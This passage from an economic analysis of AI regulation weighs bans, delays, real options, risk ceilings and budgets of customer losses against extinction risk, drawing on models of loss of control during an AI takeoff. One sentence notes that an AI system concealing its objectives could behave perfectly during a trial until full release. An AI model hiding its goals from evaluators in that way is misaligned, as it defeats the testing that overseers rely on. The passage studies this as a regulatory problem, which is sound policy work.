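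Rules can also raise the risk. If a year's ban on an American lab leads a foreign lab to release a system with a 6% chance of causing extinction, the ban has raised the risk by one percentage point. In the worked case, before discounting, the ban's benefits exceed its costs only if the chance of such a foreign release is below about 48%. Even without a rival, delay prolongs exposure to existing AI systems, as in Gan's model of the race.

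The analysis should count a rule's net effect on extinction risk. A rule that is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount fails the cost-benefit test at every discount rate. This is a reason to design rules that also apply to rivals, or that improve safety without shifting development elsewhere.

Complying with a rule may cost less than the delay it causes. Suppose the $10 billion rule also delays a powerful system by a month. Under the earlier assumption that the system adds 10% to GDP, the country loses $258 billion of output. If the system would also have prevented a tenth of American deaths, about 25,000 more people die in that month, a loss valued at another $250 billion. At a 2% discount rate, the smallest reduction in risk that justifies the rule rises from 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 4,700. An agency that counted only compliance costs would miss 85% of the total. The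 rule's benefits would still far exceed its costs if it reduced the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, so these losses are a stronger argument for precise rules than against regulation.

### Waiting to learn

For irreversible outcomes such as extinction, Freeman and Groom prefer a method called real options, in which a real option is the ability to decide later, with more information. In the earlier example, the risk from a release is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%. If the system added 10% to American output forever, the extra output would be worth $155 trillion at a discount rate of 2%.

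| Policy | Average net gain for Americans |
|---|---|
| Release now | −$23 trillion |
| Never release | 0 |
| Find out the risk within a year and release only if it is 0.1% | +$74 trillion |

All of the value of waiting a year comes from the chance to cancel the release if the risk turns out to be 9.9%, since the wait itself does not make the system safer. Because the government can learn and decide again, the range of possible risks matters here as well as the average.

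The result depends on where the information comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) contrasts two models. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's (2024) model, society learns about a technology's risks over time, so it should adopt the technology gradually. They also find that faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

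Joshua Gans replied in 2025 that people may discover harms only by using the technology. If so, they learn nothing by waiting and would find the problems sooner if they adopted it faster. His case is stronger if people can stop using the technology once they find a problem. In the example, a government that learned nothing during the year would still face the same average loss of $23 trillion at the end.

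A limited trial might satisfy both sides. If it revealed the true risk and carried a hundredth of the danger of a full release, its expected cost in lives would be $1.7 trillion, far less than the $74 trillion the information would be worth. Gans's argument works well for harms that appear early and that people can undo, such as misinformation. For extinction, however, the trial has to be both safe and informative, and a system that concealed its objectives could behave perfectly until the full release. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument has a different weakness, because waiting helps only if somebody uses the time for research.

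### Fixing the risk or fixing the cost

A government can avoid putting a price on lives by setting a limit on either the risk or the cost in advance. The AI Futures Project proposes a risk ceiling, under which no company may create more than, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors. The monthly risk accumulates, so a lab that stayed at this limit for 30 months would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe, and three such labs would together have a 59% chance.

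Gan combines a ceiling close to this one with a deadline. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. The calculation uses the same takeoff scenario as Gan's model of the race, with a 75% chance of losing control of AI at full speed. Without safety research, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve the hazard nearly six times. This takes about 17 months even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety. The lab has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

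The lab also needs time to develop the system. Gan's solution is to do the safety research first and then repeat the full-speed schedule. Computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can follow that schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use most of the rest for more safety research.

This plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% at the lowest safety-research productivity for which it works. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years' services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, a lab can keep both promises with 7.5 months of initial safety work, and customers lose 4.1%.

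Gan does not convert lost services into lives, but this can be done with the break-even test. If the services are worth 10% of American GDP, 13% of five years' worth is about $2 trillion. The plan's benefits then exceed its cost if more than about 1 in 1,100 losses of control would kill everyone. Someone who believes the 75% figure can easily accept that. The result depends on that assumption and on assessors being able to measure a monthly hazard that nobody has yet measured.

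The other option is to limit what customers may lose and reduce the risk as far as possible within that limit. In Gan's paper on computing power, the limit is 11.5% of the services customers would receive during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The lab starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. If it moves computing power from customers to safety, and moves more of it early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the risk at full speed is instead 25%, it falls to 14%. Moving more early helps because early safety research protects against all the later dangers, while computing power becomes more valuable to customers as the models improve.

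Taking computing power for safety research from capability research, rather than from customers, would give safety research more time but delay better models. Which source is better depends on what happens when capability research ends. If the lab can immediately use the freed computing power to serve customers, delay harms them a great deal, and the computing power for safety should come from their share. If less than 63.5% of the computing power would serve them afterwards, delay harms them less, and capability research is the better source. A larger safety budget makes capability research the better source in more cases, because each further cut in customers' computing power harms them more than the last.

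| Rule | What the government fixes | What remains uncertain | What inspectors have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's wait | The release date | The risk at release | Whether the lab has released the system |
| A risk ceiling | The monthly hazard | The length of the delay | The hazard itself |
| A budget of lost services, spent on safety | The cost to customers | The remaining risk | How the lab uses its computing power |

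Weitzman pointed out in 1974 that a regulator who fixes one quantity leaves another uncertain. A ceiling on risk protects the public if safety research proves disappointing, but the delay may then last for years. A fixed budget limits the cost but leaves the public with whatever risk remains.

The budget is probably easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips and cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder. In Gan's simulations, a regulator who commits to a fixed share before knowing how well safety research works loses little, unless the safety work also makes the models more capable.
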